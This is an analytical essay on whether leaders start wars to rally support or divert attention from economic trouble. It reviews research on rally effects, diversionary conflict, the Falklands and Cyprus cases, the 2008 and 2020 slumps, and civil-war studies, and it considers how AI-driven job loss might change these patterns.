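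Researchers tended to prefer this account until 2001. A lack of criticism alone was a poor explanation for the reaction to the September 11 attacks, because people also became more attached to the nation and its institutions. Americans had also come to think better of Congress and even of the economy during the 1991 Gulf War. Favourable news about the president alone would have given them no obvious reason to change their minds about Congress.

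The two accounts are compatible. In a grave emergency, patriotic feeling may start the rally and also make opposition politicians afraid to criticize the leader. As the danger recedes, people think as party supporters again, opposition politicians resume their criticism, and the rally fades. In a minor crisis there is little patriotic feeling, so most of the effect depends on what politicians say.

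The public may also suspect a leader's motives. Colaresi (2007) argued that people are less likely to rally if they have reason to think a president created a crisis for personal benefit, for instance because the president is losing popularity, faces a scandal or is close to an election. This makes a rally least likely for the leaders who most need one. Mass job loss could put a leader in this position, since the public would know that the government had a motive to distract them.

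### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader. President Donald Trump said the aim was to set back Iran's nuclear ambitions. A ceasefire ran from 8 April to 8 July, and there have been periodic clashes since (Trapnell, 2026, *How Trump's approval rating with military has changed since Iran war*). Past experience suggested that a full-scale air war like this one would produce a sizable rally in public support for the president.

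Trump's approval did not rise after the attack. It averaged 41% just before the attack and 39% by 7 April, according to Ramsay and Gallagher (2026), in *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag*, a University of Maryland review of American polling. His approval had already fallen from 50% to 41% in the thirteen months between his inauguration and the attack. At that pace it would have dropped by almost a point in those five and a half weeks without a war, so the war's own effect by early April was probably small. Approval began dropping again in late July, after heavier fighting killed several Americans, and by mid-August it was five points below its pre-war level.

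Other polls show the same pattern, although their figures are not strictly comparable because pollsters use different methods. In June, as the two countries signed a deal, 37% approved of Trump's performance and 65% disapproved of his handling of Iran (Scripps News, *Trump's approval on Iran stays low despite new deal*, 2026). His approval was at a record low of 32% in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll (Lange, *Poll*, 2026). It was 32% again in a November poll, in which 31% supported the war (Israel National News, *Support for Trump and war against Iran at a low*, 2026). Even among serving members of the armed forces, who lean conservative, approval fell from 53% in August 2025 to 42% in October 2026.

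The war did not cause all of this. Ramsay and Gallagher point out that the government also imposed large tariffs and used lethal force against people protesting against its immigration policy. Because these actions could have hidden a rally, they looked for signs of one in poll questions about the war itself. Support for the war ranged from 40% to 50% in the first days, depending on the pollster and the wording, and was in the thirties in most polls after the first week. The government's actions and explanations did not seem to win people over on any question.

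Part of the reason may be that the government did little to prepare the public. In *Does U.S. public opinion support President Trump on the war in Iran?*, Hurley contrasts the Iran war with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which George W. Bush's administration spent six months arguing for. Public support for that invasion lasted nearly a year, although the argument proved deeply flawed. In 2026 the government made no such effort, and then announced five aims at once, from destroying Iran's missiles to encouraging Iranians to overthrow their rulers. Someone who wanted only to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon could not tell what else they were supporting.

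In early March, 59% of Americans also said that Iran had not posed an imminent military threat, although most regarded it as a threat of some kind. Only 27% thought that their government had made enough effort at diplomacy. These answers support the patriotism account, because they fit Coser's condition that people must feel threatened as a group. But the account based on criticism would also predict no rally, because leading Democrats called the attack a war of choice from the start. The polls therefore cannot separate the two explanations, though they do show that most people made up their minds almost at once, before a long public debate could have persuaded them.

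The war also made some problems at home worse. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a narrow sea route for much of the world's oil, and oil rose above $100 a barrel. By early June consumer prices were 3.8% higher than a year before, which wiped out that year's gains in real wages, according to Brookings' *The political consequences of the Iran war* (2026). Ramsay and Gallagher warn against blaming petrol prices for all of the opposition, because much of it came before people had felt the increase. Still, a leader who goes to war to distract voters from economic trouble might add to that trouble.

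A smaller operation shortly before had gone better politically. In late December 2025, only 21% of Americans supported using force to overthrow Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Three weeks later, after American forces had captured him, 40% supported it, and support among Republicans had risen from 43% to 78% (Chatham House's *Trump, the polls, and the war with Iran* (2026)). People often come to support a policy that has quickly succeeded, and a leader who gambles on a conflict may be hoping for this more than for a rally. But this support was for one operation, and Trump's overall approval rating was no higher than 41% by the end of February.

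These polls don't show why Trump went to war. People who suspect a diversion can point to his falling approval and the congressional elections due that November. He also knew of the idea, having repeatedly predicted in 2012 that Barack Obama would attack Iran to improve his poll numbers. On the other side, Trump could not run for president again. In 2019, when he still could, he called off a strike on Iran, apparently after a warning that war would cost him re-election. Chatham House argues that by 2026 he cared more about his legacy and was willing to lose popularity for it, which is nearly the opposite of a diversion. He had also used force in several other countries and often said it worked.

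The timing fits either view. Three days before the attack, a poll found that 51% of Americans would favour military action to stop Iran from making nuclear weapons. This could have encouraged a president who wanted a rally in public support, or equally one who wanted to destroy the nuclear programme and hoped voters would accept it. Most presidents have some trouble at home whenever they use force, so its presence is weak evidence about motive.

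The war weakens the finding, based on very few cases, that full-scale wars reliably produce large rallies in public support for the leader. Trump's party lost both houses of Congress in November. Future leaders may conclude that an unpopular war is a poor way to recover support, unless they think they could win faster or explain themselves better.

### Polarization and AI-made persuasion

Political polarization probably makes rallies smaller. Suppose 40% of adults lean towards the president's party and 85% of them approve of the president, while 10% of everyone else does. Overall approval is 34 + 6 = 40%. If the president won over every doubter on their own side, approval would rise by just six points. Winning over a quarter of the critics outside the party would add 13.5 points, but in a polarized country those people are unlikely to change their minds. In an April 2026 poll, 89% of Democrats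 opposed the Iran war, compared with 20% of Republicans.

Polarization could weaken the motive to gamble for the same reason. If few people change sides whatever happens, the outcome of a war has less effect on a leader's chance of survival. In the earlier example, suppose that victory raised that chance only to 30% and defeat lowered it only to 10%. Fighting would then give the leader an 18% chance of survival, slightly worse than the 20% in peacetime. This might not hold for a leader whose main danger comes from inside the party. The Republican response to the capture of Maduro suggests that a quick success can still unite a president's own supporters.

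The effect of AI-made persuasion is harder to predict, and the studies in Murray's review came too early to test it. A government could use AI to write messages for different kinds of voters and to answer their objections one by one. This would probably help most in the months before a war, when Hurley thinks presidents have the best chance of changing minds. A persuasion campaign like the one before the invasion of Iraq might need less time and fewer people. In a democracy, opponents of the war could use the same tools, so the net effect might be small.

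AI could also change how long a government keeps its early advantage in information. Outside analysts could use AI to check official claims against satellite images and video within hours, which would give opposition politicians the confidence to criticize sooner. But convincing fakes might make people distrust all such evidence and believe their own party.

The danger seems greater where a government controls the media. It could use AI to persuade people while keeping critics from doing the same, and it could fabricate evidence of an attack to make the whole population feel threatened. Public support for the leader could plausibly rise more than it would elsewhere, though the increase might not last. Even a very persuasive government would struggle to hide a long war from people whose relatives were dying in it or who could no longer afford fuel.

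## Whether governments facing bad economies start more conflicts

If leaders in trouble can gain from a conflict abroad, governments should start more conflicts when their economies are doing badly. Political scientists have tested this prediction for decades and still disagree. One difficulty is that studies use different measures of "doing badly", such as slow growth, high inflation, strikes, or a leader who is about to lose office. Mass job loss caused by AI would cause some of these problems but not others, so the choice of measure matters more for AI than for ordinary recessions.

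### American presidents

Much of the later work builds on *The President and the Political Use of Force* (Ostrom and Job, 1986), which examines when American presidents after the Second World War used armed force for political ends. Ostrom and Job took their cases from a list in Blechman and Kaplan's *Force Without War*. They assumed that presidents can't weigh every consideration and so rely on a fairly simple rule, based on conditions abroad, conditions at home and their own political standing. All three helped to explain when presidents used force.

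Mitchell and Moore (2002), in *Presidential Uses of Force During the Cold War*, re-examined this result and objected to how Ostrom and Job had counted uses of force. Their yes-or-no measure treated a period with four uses of force the same as a period with one, and it left out minor uses. A clash with a rival also makes another clash soon afterwards more likely, so presidents' decisions to use force are not independent of each other. After correcting for these problems, Mitchell and Moore found that conditions abroad affected these decisions more than either approval or the economy did.

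Overall approval may also be the wrong measure. Morgan and Bickers (1992), in *Domestic Discontent and the External Use of Force*, argued that leaders worry most about losing the groups that keep them in power, and that leaders who want a diversion will choose something short of war. They compared American uses of force from 1953 to 1976 with support for the president within the president's own party, and found strong evidence for their version of the theory. On this view, a president with 40% approval and a loyal party has less reason to seek a conflict abroad than one with 50% approval who is losing the party's support.

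The disagreement has continued since. The notes to *The Dividends of Diversion* (2009) list ten studies that found that American, British or Israeli leaders used force as a diversion, and five that dispute this for the United States. We shouldn't count each study as independent evidence, because most statistical work on American policy uses one of two lists of military actions, so many of the studies analyse the same events.

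### Comparisons across countries

Studies of many countries have far more cases to work with. In *Does the Diversionary Use of Force Threaten the Democratic Peace?*, Oneal and Tir (2006) tested whether a weak economy could tempt elected leaders into conflict and so break the democratic peace, the well-established pattern that democracies very rarely fight each other. Using data on pairs of states from 1921 to 2001, they found that low growth made democracies more likely to start disputes in which people died, even against other democracies, but had no such effect on autocracies. Growth was seldom low enough to cancel out the democratic peace, so an ordinary recession would not make two democracies as dangerous to each other as other pairs of states are.

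Studies disagree about whether democracies are more likely than other governments to use conflict abroad to divert attention from trouble at home, so neither answer is a sound basis for a forecast. It is plausible that democracies would respond more strongly to a bad economy, because voters can remove a leader over it and an autocrat's subjects usually can't. *The Dividends of Diversion*, which covers foreign military interventions by 140 countries between 1950 and 1996, also finds that mature democracies are more prone to divert than non-democracies and gain more from it. Its method is meant to separate the effect of domestic trouble on intervention from the reverse effect. However, three other research teams cited in its notes concluded that democracies divert less, and another found no difference between types of government when the trouble was economic hardship.

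A leader also needs something to fight about. *Contentious Issues as Opportunities for Diversionary Behavior* therefore looks at states with competing claims to territory, sea areas or cross-border rivers. Each observation covers one state's behaviour towards one other state in one year. States with such a claim were more likely to start militarized disputes. Among these states, the risk was higher if inflation was high, if the claim was very important to them, or if they had already used force over it.

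This is some of the better evidence for diversion, because it compares governments that all had a quarrel they could escalate. It doesn't prove that inflation caused the disputes. Governments preparing to use force often pay for it by borrowing or printing money, which pushes up prices. Governments too weak to control inflation may also be worse at managing disputes.

The most direct test of the theory suggests the opposite, that leaders are less likely to start conflicts when their jobs are at risk. In a diversion, the economy matters because it threatens the leader's job, so Chiozza and Goemans, in *Peace Through Insecurity*, studied that threat itself. They collected data on 1,505 leaders in 162 countries from 1919 to 1992, with a separate record for each leader in each year to avoid attributing one leader's decision to another. For example, they attribute the crisis the United States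 started with Guatemala in 1953 to Eisenhower, who had just taken office, rather than to Truman.

The obstacle is that the influence can run both ways. Leaders may start crises because they are insecure, but they may also be insecure because they start crises. Chiozza and Goemans dealt with this in two steps:

1. They estimated each leader's risk of losing office and propensity to start a crisis from background facts about the leader and the country.
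2. They used the estimated risk of losing office to predict who started crises, and the estimated propensity to start crises to predict who lost office.

This method works only if some of the background facts affect just one of the two outcomes, losing office or starting a crisis. The study assumed, for instance, that a leader's age and how long leaders in that country usually stay in office affect the risk of losing office but not the willingness to start a crisis. It also assumed that other facts, such as how many borders the country has, affect the willingness to start a crisis but not the risk of losing office.

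Leaders with a low risk of losing office were about three times as likely to start a crisis as leaders with a high risk. The average leader had only about a 1% chance of starting one in any given year, so even secure leaders rarely did. Democratic leaders had a 0.7% chance, about half that of autocrats, and Chiozza and Goemans attribute the difference to democratic leaders being less secure. Oneal and Tir could also be right, since democracies could start fewer conflicts overall even if a slump raises their chance of starting one more than it does for autocracies.

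Secure leaders would be more aggressive because they can survive a failure. Ostrom and Job had suggested much the same about American presidents, who in their model use force more readily when high approval gives them some protection. Later researchers cite their study as the starting point for statistical work on diversion, but it partly supports the opposite idea.

Economic growth had two opposing effects in these data, and they roughly cancelled out. Faster growth made leaders more secure, which made them more likely to start crises, but apart from its effect on security, it made them less likely to start one. Someone who looked only at the overall link between growth and crises would have found none, and might have wrongly concluded that the economy was irrelevant.

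Chiozza and Goemans conclude that we should reject both the diversionary theory and gambling for resurrection, but their evidence is stronger against the first. Gambling for resurrection requires that victory make leaders safer, which they did find, and that desperate leaders start more crises, which their method could easily miss. The method estimates a single trend from the most secure leaders to the least secure. If most leaders become more cautious as their position weakens, and only the few who are nearly certain to lose office start to gamble, the estimated trend will still show caution. A leader's age and the country's history of short-lived governments are also better measures of lasting insecurity than of a sudden collapse in support, which mass job loss might cause.

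### What surprise interest-rate rises show

In all of these studies, something else, such as a bad government or existing tension with a rival, could have caused both the economic trouble and the conflict. Foster and Warren (2016), in *Testing electoral theories of US military deployment*, tried to avoid this problem by using economic shocks unrelated to foreign policy.

The shocks came from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its officials usually change interest rates in response to what they expect the economy to do, so a simple comparison of interest rates and conflict would be misleading. If they expected a war to cause inflation, for example, they might raise rates before it started. The economists Christina and David Romer had estimated how the Federal Reserve normally responds to its own internal forecasts. Suppose its forecasts would normally lead it to raise rates by half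 a percentage point, but it raised them by a full point. The extra half point is the shock. Because the forecasts don't explain it, the prospect of war probably doesn't either, although Foster and Warren say only that the shocks are "arguably" independent of that prospect.

A surprise rise in interest rates should weaken the economy and make the president less popular. If presidents use force to divert attention from problems at home, they should then use it more often. Foster and Warren tracked several monthly measures for four years after a surprise rise of one point, controlling for the time of year and each measure's own movements over the previous two years. Their data on the use of force came from an extended version of the Blechman and Kaplan list, which runs to 1995.

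American uses of force did not change significantly at any point in the four years. Members of Congress introduced fewer bills on foreign policy in the first six months, and again around month 28. Presidents may also have issued fewer executive orders on foreign policy, though these results met only a looser standard of significance. If anything, politicians responded to economic trouble by paying more attention to problems at home.

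Foster and Warren found no effect on the use of force, but they warn that their test may have been too weak to detect one. Their results for approval also call for caution. Approval did not fall significantly until 39 months after the shock, and then only briefly. They take this as confirmation that the shocks hurt presidents, which seems generous. If 48 separate months are tested at the usual 5% standard, two or three will look significant by chance even if the shocks have no effect. (The months here are not independent, so the exact number doesn't apply, but the problem does.) And 39 months is most of a presidential term, so many of the presidents who suffered the shock would have faced re-election or left office before their approval fell.

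If the shocks hardly affected approval, they provide little evidence about how presidents behave when approval falls. Foster and Warren mention that approval might have held up because presidents used force to protect it, but then the use of force should have increased. The list of military actions also counts a minor show of strength the same as a major operation. Later research found that the interest-rate measure works less well after 1988.

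The study still counts against claims that ordinary downturns regularly push presidents into conflict, because an effect that large and regular would probably have shown up in the results. It is much less informative about unemployment of 10% to 20%, because a one-point surprise in interest rates does far less economic damage.

### The Falklands and Cyprus

Case studies can provide evidence of motive that statistics can't. *The Limits of Diversion* (Fravel 2010) examines two wars that the theory should easily explain, Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974. Fravel found surprisingly little evidence of domestic motives in either case, so we should doubt that they matter much elsewhere.

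The immediate cause of Turkey's invasion of Cyprus was a coup on the island. On 15 July 1974, officers backed by the military government in Greece overthrew the Cypriot president, and it looked as if Cyprus might soon become part of Greece. Turkey invaded five days later. Its prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, led a shaky coalition and became very popular after the invasion, but this is poor evidence that he invaded to win support, because almost any Turkish government would have had a strong reason to act.

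The Falklands War is harder to judge. Argentine inflation had returned to triple digits in 1980, and labour organizations called a large demonstration for 30 March 1982. Argentine forces landed on 2 April. E-International Relations' *The Falklands War* states that the military government brought the invasion forward from October because of economic and social unrest. This suggests that the economy may have played a part. But the ruling officers had decided to invade by 26 March, so the demonstration could have prompted their decision only if they anticipated it.

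The Argentine government also had reasons to invade the Falklands that had nothing to do with unrest. Britain had decided to withdraw HMS *Endurance*, its patrol ship in the area, and had passed a law that took full citizenship away from many of the islanders. The Argentine government could easily have concluded that Britain no longer cared much about the islands.

Oakes (2006), in *Diversionary War and Argentina's Invasion of the Falkland Islands*, defends a version of the diversionary explanation in which a foreign conflict is one of several ways a government can respond to unrest. Earlier work had mostly looked for a direct link between unrest and the use of force. A government can also introduce reforms that satisfy its opponents, or it can repress them. Both are expensive, and a government that can't raise enough money for either may turn to a conflict abroad. The Argentine government,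 with its economy in crisis, was in this position. If Oakes is right, even severe unrest will usually not lead to war, because most governments have other options.

Newer evidence counts against the diversionary reading. After the war, an Argentine commission secretly interviewed the three members of the military government and many other officials under oath. Its chairman asked them directly whether they had invaded to distract the public. The government released the records in 2012, and *Was the Malvinas/Falklands a Diversionary War?* (Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino, 2019) concludes that the records contradict the usual account. The paper instead attributes the invasion to Argentina's long decline relative to its neighbours. According to prospect theory, people judge outcomes against a reference point and take bigger risks to recover a loss than to make a gain. Argentina's rulers saw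 the islands as lost territory, and they made the decision in a small group, without the diplomats and intelligence officials who might have talked them out of it.

This testimony deserves some weight, but not too much. The officers had just lost a war, and admitting that they had sent conscripts to die for the sake of their own popularity would have been the most damaging answer they could give. They may also have had more than one motive. Argentina had claimed the islands for well over a century, so the government plausibly wanted them anyway, and trouble at home may have affected when it invaded more than whether it did. Even an effect on timing would matter, because waiting until October might have allowed more time for diplomacy or for the government to change its mind.

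### Why the results conflict

If other governments avoid a leader who wants a conflict to distract from problems at home, that desire can be hidden in the data. Suppose a leader normally has ten disagreements a year that could turn into armed disputes, and lets two of them do so. When the leader is in trouble at home, the share rises from 20% to 30%, but other governments notice and become careful enough that only seven such disagreements arise. The expected number of disputes is then 2.1, so the count would barely change even though the leader had become 50% more willing to use force.

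Fordham (2005), in *Strategic conflict avoidance and the diversionary use of force*, looked for this behaviour among rivals of the United States, using databases of governments' day-to-day actions towards each other, and found qualified support for it. Rivals will hold back only if they see the trouble coming and believe that it makes the other side dangerous. They might instead decide, as in the earlier bargaining examples, that a country in turmoil is likely to back down, and press it harder.

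*Domestic Political Problems and Strategic Engagement* argues that very strong states, and states with domestic troubles of their own, will not avoid a leader who may want a conflict to distract from problems at home. Its tests on data from 1946 to 2000 are consistent with this.

That may help explain an odd result about whom troubled leaders confront. Peace Science Digest's *The House Is On Fire, Should We Go To War?* summarizes a 2017 study by Kyle Haynes, who compared conflict data with records of riots, strikes and demonstrations. Leaders facing unrest were more likely to start conflicts with states stronger than their own. They were not more likely to target neighbours or traditional enemies, and seemed, if anything, to avoid traditional enemies. *Diversion for All?* likewise argues that domestic problems make weak states more likely to attack strong ones.

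This is surprising if leaders simply want a victory, since a weak opponent would be easier to beat. Haynes argues that they want to look competent, and that standing up to a powerful country is more impressive than bullying a small one. But the same pattern could appear if weaker states avoid disputes by giving way or keeping quiet while stronger ones don't bother. The disputes that remain would then be mostly with stronger states. Either way, most militarized disputes end well short of war, so a leader can gain from defying a great power without expecting to defeat it.

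Opportunities for conflict also vary for reasons unrelated to the leader. A president who used force twice in a year with three foreign emergencies was arguably more aggressive than one who used it three times in a year with ten. Researchers have tried to count these opportunities by searching newspapers for foreign crises. Foster and Warren object that foreign news competes for space with scandals and economic news. A recession could push foreign crises out of the papers, so that presidents appear to have had fewer opportunities to use force than they did. They would then look more aggressive in bad times even if their behaviour had not changed.

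Government incompetence can also make it look as if bad economies cause conflict. A government that manages its economy badly may also manage disputes badly, so the two failures will occur together without either causing the other. This could account for some of the findings that support diversion. But if AI causes unemployment in well-run and badly run countries alike, there is no reason to expect that unemployment to coincide with badly managed disputes.

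Leaders can also respond to discontent without starting a conflict, which makes the link between economic trouble and conflict weaker on average and very different from one country to another. A rich government can spend money on the people who are suffering, and a government with a large police force can arrest its critics. Even a leader who wants to look good on the world stage doesn't need a war. A summit meeting, for example, costs less than an air strike and is much less likely to go wrong. Burbach's *Diversionary temptations* found that presidents' approval rose modestly after they used force, and that they could get similar gains from other dramatic acts of foreign policy.

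### How an AI shock would differ

Slow growth is a poor measure of hardship if AI raises output while jobs disappear. To apply Oneal and Tir's result to that case, we would need to know why slow growth made democracies more likely to start fatal disputes. If the cause was voter anger, AI-driven job loss could have the same effect even during a boom. If the cause was that governments lacked money to help people, a boom would remove the problem, provided that governments could tax the gains. These explanations are hard to separate in the historical data because voter anger and government budget shortfalls tended to occur together.

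High inflation is a less likely result of AI. Automation should make many services cheaper, and people without jobs spend less and can't demand higher wages. Heavy spending on data centres and electricity could raise some prices for a while, but inflation would probably stay far below the rates Argentina had in the early 1980s. The finding that inflation makes armed disputes over territory and rivers more likely is therefore little direct reason to worry about AI.

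Mass unemployment would certainly make many leaders less secure, which, according to Chiozza and Goemans, should make them less likely to start crises. Their results suggest that in a normal slump, weak growth pushes leaders towards conflict and insecurity holds them back, so the two effects roughly cancel out. Taken literally, the results also imply that in an AI boom with high unemployment, strong growth and insecure leaders would both reduce the risk. But this extrapolates far beyond their data. Chiozza and Goemans measured growth by energy use per person, which a country can now raise by building data centres, whether or not most of its people are better off.

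Who loses their jobs would matter too. Few leaders depend mainly on the support of young people seeking office jobs, who seem to have lost the most so far. If Morgan and Bickers are right, leaders would have more reason to worry once job losses reached their own party's core supporters. That could happen early for a party that relies on educated professionals.

Governments that profit from AI should also have better options than war. They could pay for generous unemployment benefits or create public jobs, and an autocratic government could use AI to watch its opponents and make repression easier. These options would reduce the need for a diversion. A country is more likely to meet Oakes's conditions if it loses jobs to AI while the profits go abroad. India, for example, employs millions of people in software and office work for foreign companies. If those companies switched to AI, India would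 lose wages and tax revenue, while most of the gains would probably go to firms in the United States. India may well cope without looking for a conflict, because its economy is large and varied and both Pakistan and China have nuclear weapons. But unlike many richer countries, it has long-standing territorial claims, against both neighbours, that make a diversion possible.

AI could also make other governments less cautious towards a leader in trouble. A normal recession may hit one country much harder than its rival, and the rival can avoid a confrontation until the trouble passes. AI could cause unemployment in both countries at about the same time. Both governments would then face angry voters, and each would find it harder to defend concessions to the other.

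## Whether downturns make war more or less common

Besides affecting a leader's chance of staying in office, a slump leaves the government with less money, which makes war harder to start and sustain. But it also makes ordinary people poorer, so they lose less by taking part in a war and have less reason to avoid one.

### Money and opportunity cost

A slump can cut the money available for war by a much larger percentage than it cuts output. Suppose a country's output is $100 billion and its government collects 30% of that in tax. The government spends $26 billion on pensions, debt interest and other things it can't easily reduce, and the remaining $4 billion on its armed forces. If output falls by 5%, tax revenue falls to $28.5 billion. That leaves $2.5 billion for the armed forces, a drop of more than a third.

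In early modern Europe, rulers hired mercenaries, who might stop fighting or turn on their employer if he ran out of money. *Toward a Theory of Long Waves*, a chapter in a 1988 book by the political scientist Joshua Goldstein, gives the example of Spain, whose war against France stopped after the Spanish state went bankrupt in 1596. Modern governments can borrow, print money and conscript soldiers, so a recession restrains them less, but their finances still matter. *Economics and Conflict*, a 2010 review that Schneider updated in 2023, cites a finding that governments with lower borrowing costs are more likely to win their wars, especially if they are democracies.

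People who fight give up whatever they would otherwise have earned, which economists call the opportunity cost of fighting. This cost is lower for people without work, so armies and rebel groups should find it easier to recruit in a slump. The American armed forces, for example, met all their recruiting targets in 2009, when unemployment was close to 10%. Countries have opportunity costs too. A government has less to lose by attacking a trading partner if trade between them has already collapsed.

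### Wars in good times

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in 1973 that nations tend to go to war when they feel confident. According to a Hoover Institution review, he found, in work covering about 300 years, that war became more likely as optimism about an economic recovery grew. The Sydney Institute's *The Paradoxes of War* adds that he thought trouble at home made leaders less optimistic and therefore less willing to fight. He also did not accept the Russian interior minister's supposed remark about a short victorious war as evidence that leaders start wars to distract from trouble at home.

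Blainey's argument fits the bargaining model, in which overconfidence can rule out a settlement. A government whose economy is booming could easily overrate its army as well. But historians who know that a war followed can usually find confident statements from before it, so we also need evidence from booms that ended peacefully.

*Economic Growth and Violent International Conflict* (Boehmer, 2010) uses data on states from 1875 to 1999 and finds that growth raised the risk of violent conflict with another state, while slowdowns did not. Boehmer argues that several years of growth make leaders more determined, so they are more likely to respond to a challenge with force and to escalate. *Economic Growth's Catalyzing Effect on War* (Boehmer and Sacko, 2023) also finds that growth makes war more likely, and that trade and democracy make it less likely. Boehmer and Sacko think growth makes both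 leaders and the public too optimistic about using force.

Boehmer found that growth in military spending did not raise the risk, which suggests that confidence matters more than money for weapons. That finding also makes it less likely that the result comes from governments arming for wars they already expected. His findings seem to conflict with Oneal and Tir's result that slow growth made democracies, though not autocracies, more likely to start fatal disputes. Both could be right, because starting a dispute and escalating one are different decisions.

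Some economists believe that the world economy alternates between upswings and downswings that each last roughly 25 years. They call these Kondratieff waves, after the Russian economist who described them in the 1920s. Goldstein, in *Data Analysis 3*, another chapter of his book, compared these phases with a list of 64 great-power wars that Levy had compiled for the years 1495 to 1975. (Six of the wars overlapped two phases too much to count in either.)

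| | Upswings | Downswings |
|---|---|---|
| Great-power wars | 31 | 27 |
| Share of years with a great-power war | 71% | 50% |
| Share of years with a very severe great-power war | 40% | 6% |
| Average battle deaths per year | 110,600 | 26,000 |

Great powers went to war with each other almost as often in downswings as in upswings, but their wars in upswings were far deadlier. This remains true when the twentieth century, with its two world wars, is excluded. Goldstein's main explanation is that states can afford very large wars only when their treasuries are full. He also thinks growing powers compete harder for markets and raw materials. The Second World War was an exception, since it began early in an upswing, soon after the Great Depression. Goldstein believes this one case gave rise to the popular idea that depressions cause wars.

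There are reasons to be cautious about this pattern. Economic historians dated many of the waves largely from prices, and Goldstein found that great-power wars push prices up, so a big war may help create the upswing it seems to belong to. Schneider cites a statistical test by Nathaniel Beck that found no fixed interval between the deadliest wars. Goldstein's theory doesn't need one, because his waves vary in length, but that also makes them easier to match to wars after the fact.

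Even if the pattern is real, it is weak evidence about ordinary recessions, because a downswing lasts for decades and includes many good years. It is more relevant to a long AI boom. If Goldstein is right, sustained growth would allow great powers to fight much bigger wars with each other, but would not make those wars much more frequent.

### The slumps of 2008 and 2020

After the 2008 financial crisis, several analysts predicted more repression, arms races and diversionary wars. Drezner (2014), in *The System Worked*, found no such surge in worldwide figures. The Institute for Economics and Peace, which publishes an index of peacefulness, judged the world about as peaceful in 2012 as in 2007. Violence between states had declined. Military spending had also fallen in most countries surveyed, as we would expect if governments were short of money.

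Russia fought a short war with Georgia in August 2008, before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in mid-September, as World Politics Review's *Amid Financial Crisis, 2008 Was Also a Turning Point for Conflict Management* (2018) notes. Oil prices had reached a record in July, so Russia went to war during a boom.

The crisis was severe but short. In the first year, industrial production fell faster than it had after the crash of 1929, and the drop in world trade was more than twice as large. Central banks then cut interest rates together, and within ten months the IMF had arranged more than $140 billion in loans for 17 countries. World output shrank by only 0.59% in 2009 and grew by 5.22% in 2010. In the Great Depression, it shrank by about 3% in 1930 and about 4% in each of the next two years. The years after 2008 are therefore good evidence that a financial shock need not lead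 to war if governments contain it, but we can learn little from them about a slump that lasts.

The pandemic slump of 2020 was deeper, with world output falling by about 3%, but even shorter. American unemployment briefly reached almost 15%, within the range of the rapid displacement scenario. But the government sent people money, and most of the unemployed were soon back at work.

In September 2020, Azerbaijan attacked Armenian forces in the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh, and several thousand soldiers died in six weeks. Both countries' economies were shrinking at the time. But the two countries had been fighting over the region on and off for three decades, and Azerbaijan had spent years of oil income on modern weapons. That earlier wealth explains the attack at least as well as the slump does.

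A rough calculation shows how little two slumps can tell us. At the usual rate of about one new interstate war every two years, we would expect two in the four years 2009, 2010, 2020 and 2021. Only the war over Nagorno-Karabakh began in those years. If wars start independently of each other, the chance of exactly one was:

- 37% if slumps halve the usual rate of new wars
- 27% if slumps make no difference
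- 21% if slumps raise the rate by a quarter
- 7% if slumps double it

This is some evidence against a doubling, but it hardly distinguishes between the other possibilities. Both slumps also hit nearly every country at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare with the rest.

A slump might also cause a war several years later, for example by bringing a more aggressive government to power. But the longer the delay, the more other causes could be responsible. Russia invaded Ukraine two years after the pandemic slump, when its economy had recovered and energy prices were high. The number of conflicts between states has risen since 2023, while the world economy was growing by about 3% a year.

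### Better evidence from civil wars

Researchers have much better evidence on how economic shocks affect civil wars, which are more common and often occur in countries whose incomes depend on the weather or on the world price of a few exports. The best-known study, *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004), covers 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. It used rainfall because rainfall strongly affects these economies, where farmers irrigate very little of their land, and because a civil conflict can't cause a drought. The study first estimated how changes in rainfall affected economic growth, then tested whether the part of growth that rainfall explained could predict conflict.

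Miguel and colleagues found that a fall of five percentage points in growth raised the chance of civil conflict the next year by about 12 percentage points. Conflicts with at least 25 deaths were under way in 27% of the country-years in the data, so this is an increase of almost half. The effect was not significantly different in richer or more democratic countries. The researchers thought that hardship made it easier for militias to recruit young men, and that weak governments could not stop the militias.

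In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, a reply to the earlier paper of the same title, Ciccone (2011) objected to how that paper measured rainfall. It used the change from one year to the next, which can mislead because very wet years are usually followed by normal ones. If a region that normally gets 1,000 millimetres of rain gets 1,300 one year and 1,000 the next, its rainfall has fallen by 23% without a drought. When Ciccone used the amount of rain in each year instead, conflict did not become more likely after dry years. The original result came from conflicts that broke out two years after unusually wet years, which is hard to explain by hardship. In data that ran to 2009, he found no reliable link between rainfall and conflict.

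Export prices provide another test, because most countries are too small to affect the world price of what they sell. Bazzi and Blattman (2014), in *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, found that changes in these prices had no effect on whether new conflicts began, even when the changes were large and the country was already at high risk. They found weak evidence that rising prices made existing wars shorter and less deadly. This could be because governments had more money to fight rebels, or because people had better alternatives to fighting.

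This result, too, depends on how researchers weight a country's exports when they calculate how much it gains or loses from price changes. Bazzi and Blattman updated the weights as exports changed. Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, argues that their index therefore reflects changes in quantities as well as prices. Farmers might, for instance, abandon a crop because they expect a war. He reanalysed Bazzi and Blattman's data on 118 countries from 1957 to 2007 with fixed weights, and found that a fairly large rise in farm prices (one standard deviation) made a civil war about 30% less likely to begin. With changing weights, the effect was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

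*Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2020) combines the results of 46 natural experiments, studies that use price changes with outside causes. Rising commodity prices had no effect on civil conflict on average, but higher prices for farm products reduced it and higher oil prices increased it. Farming employs many people, so higher prices give potential fighters better-paid work. Oil production employs few people, so higher prices mainly increase the income that successful rebels could capture. One of the studies found that higher banana prices increased conflict where large plantations grew the fruit, but not where small farms with many workers did.

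### Why these results do not carry over to wars between states

The main difference between a rebellion and a war between states is who decides to fight. A rebel leader has to persuade people to join, so the income they would give up matters a great deal. A government already has an army and can conscript more soldiers. Cheap recruits might make a long war easier to sustain, but they are unlikely to be the reason a government starts one.

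A shortage of money also affects the two kinds of war differently. It makes civil war more likely by weakening the government that is trying to prevent a rebellion, whereas between states it weakens a possible attacker. It could still make war between states more likely if it left a country too weak to defend itself, but that depends largely on whether the other side is short of money too.

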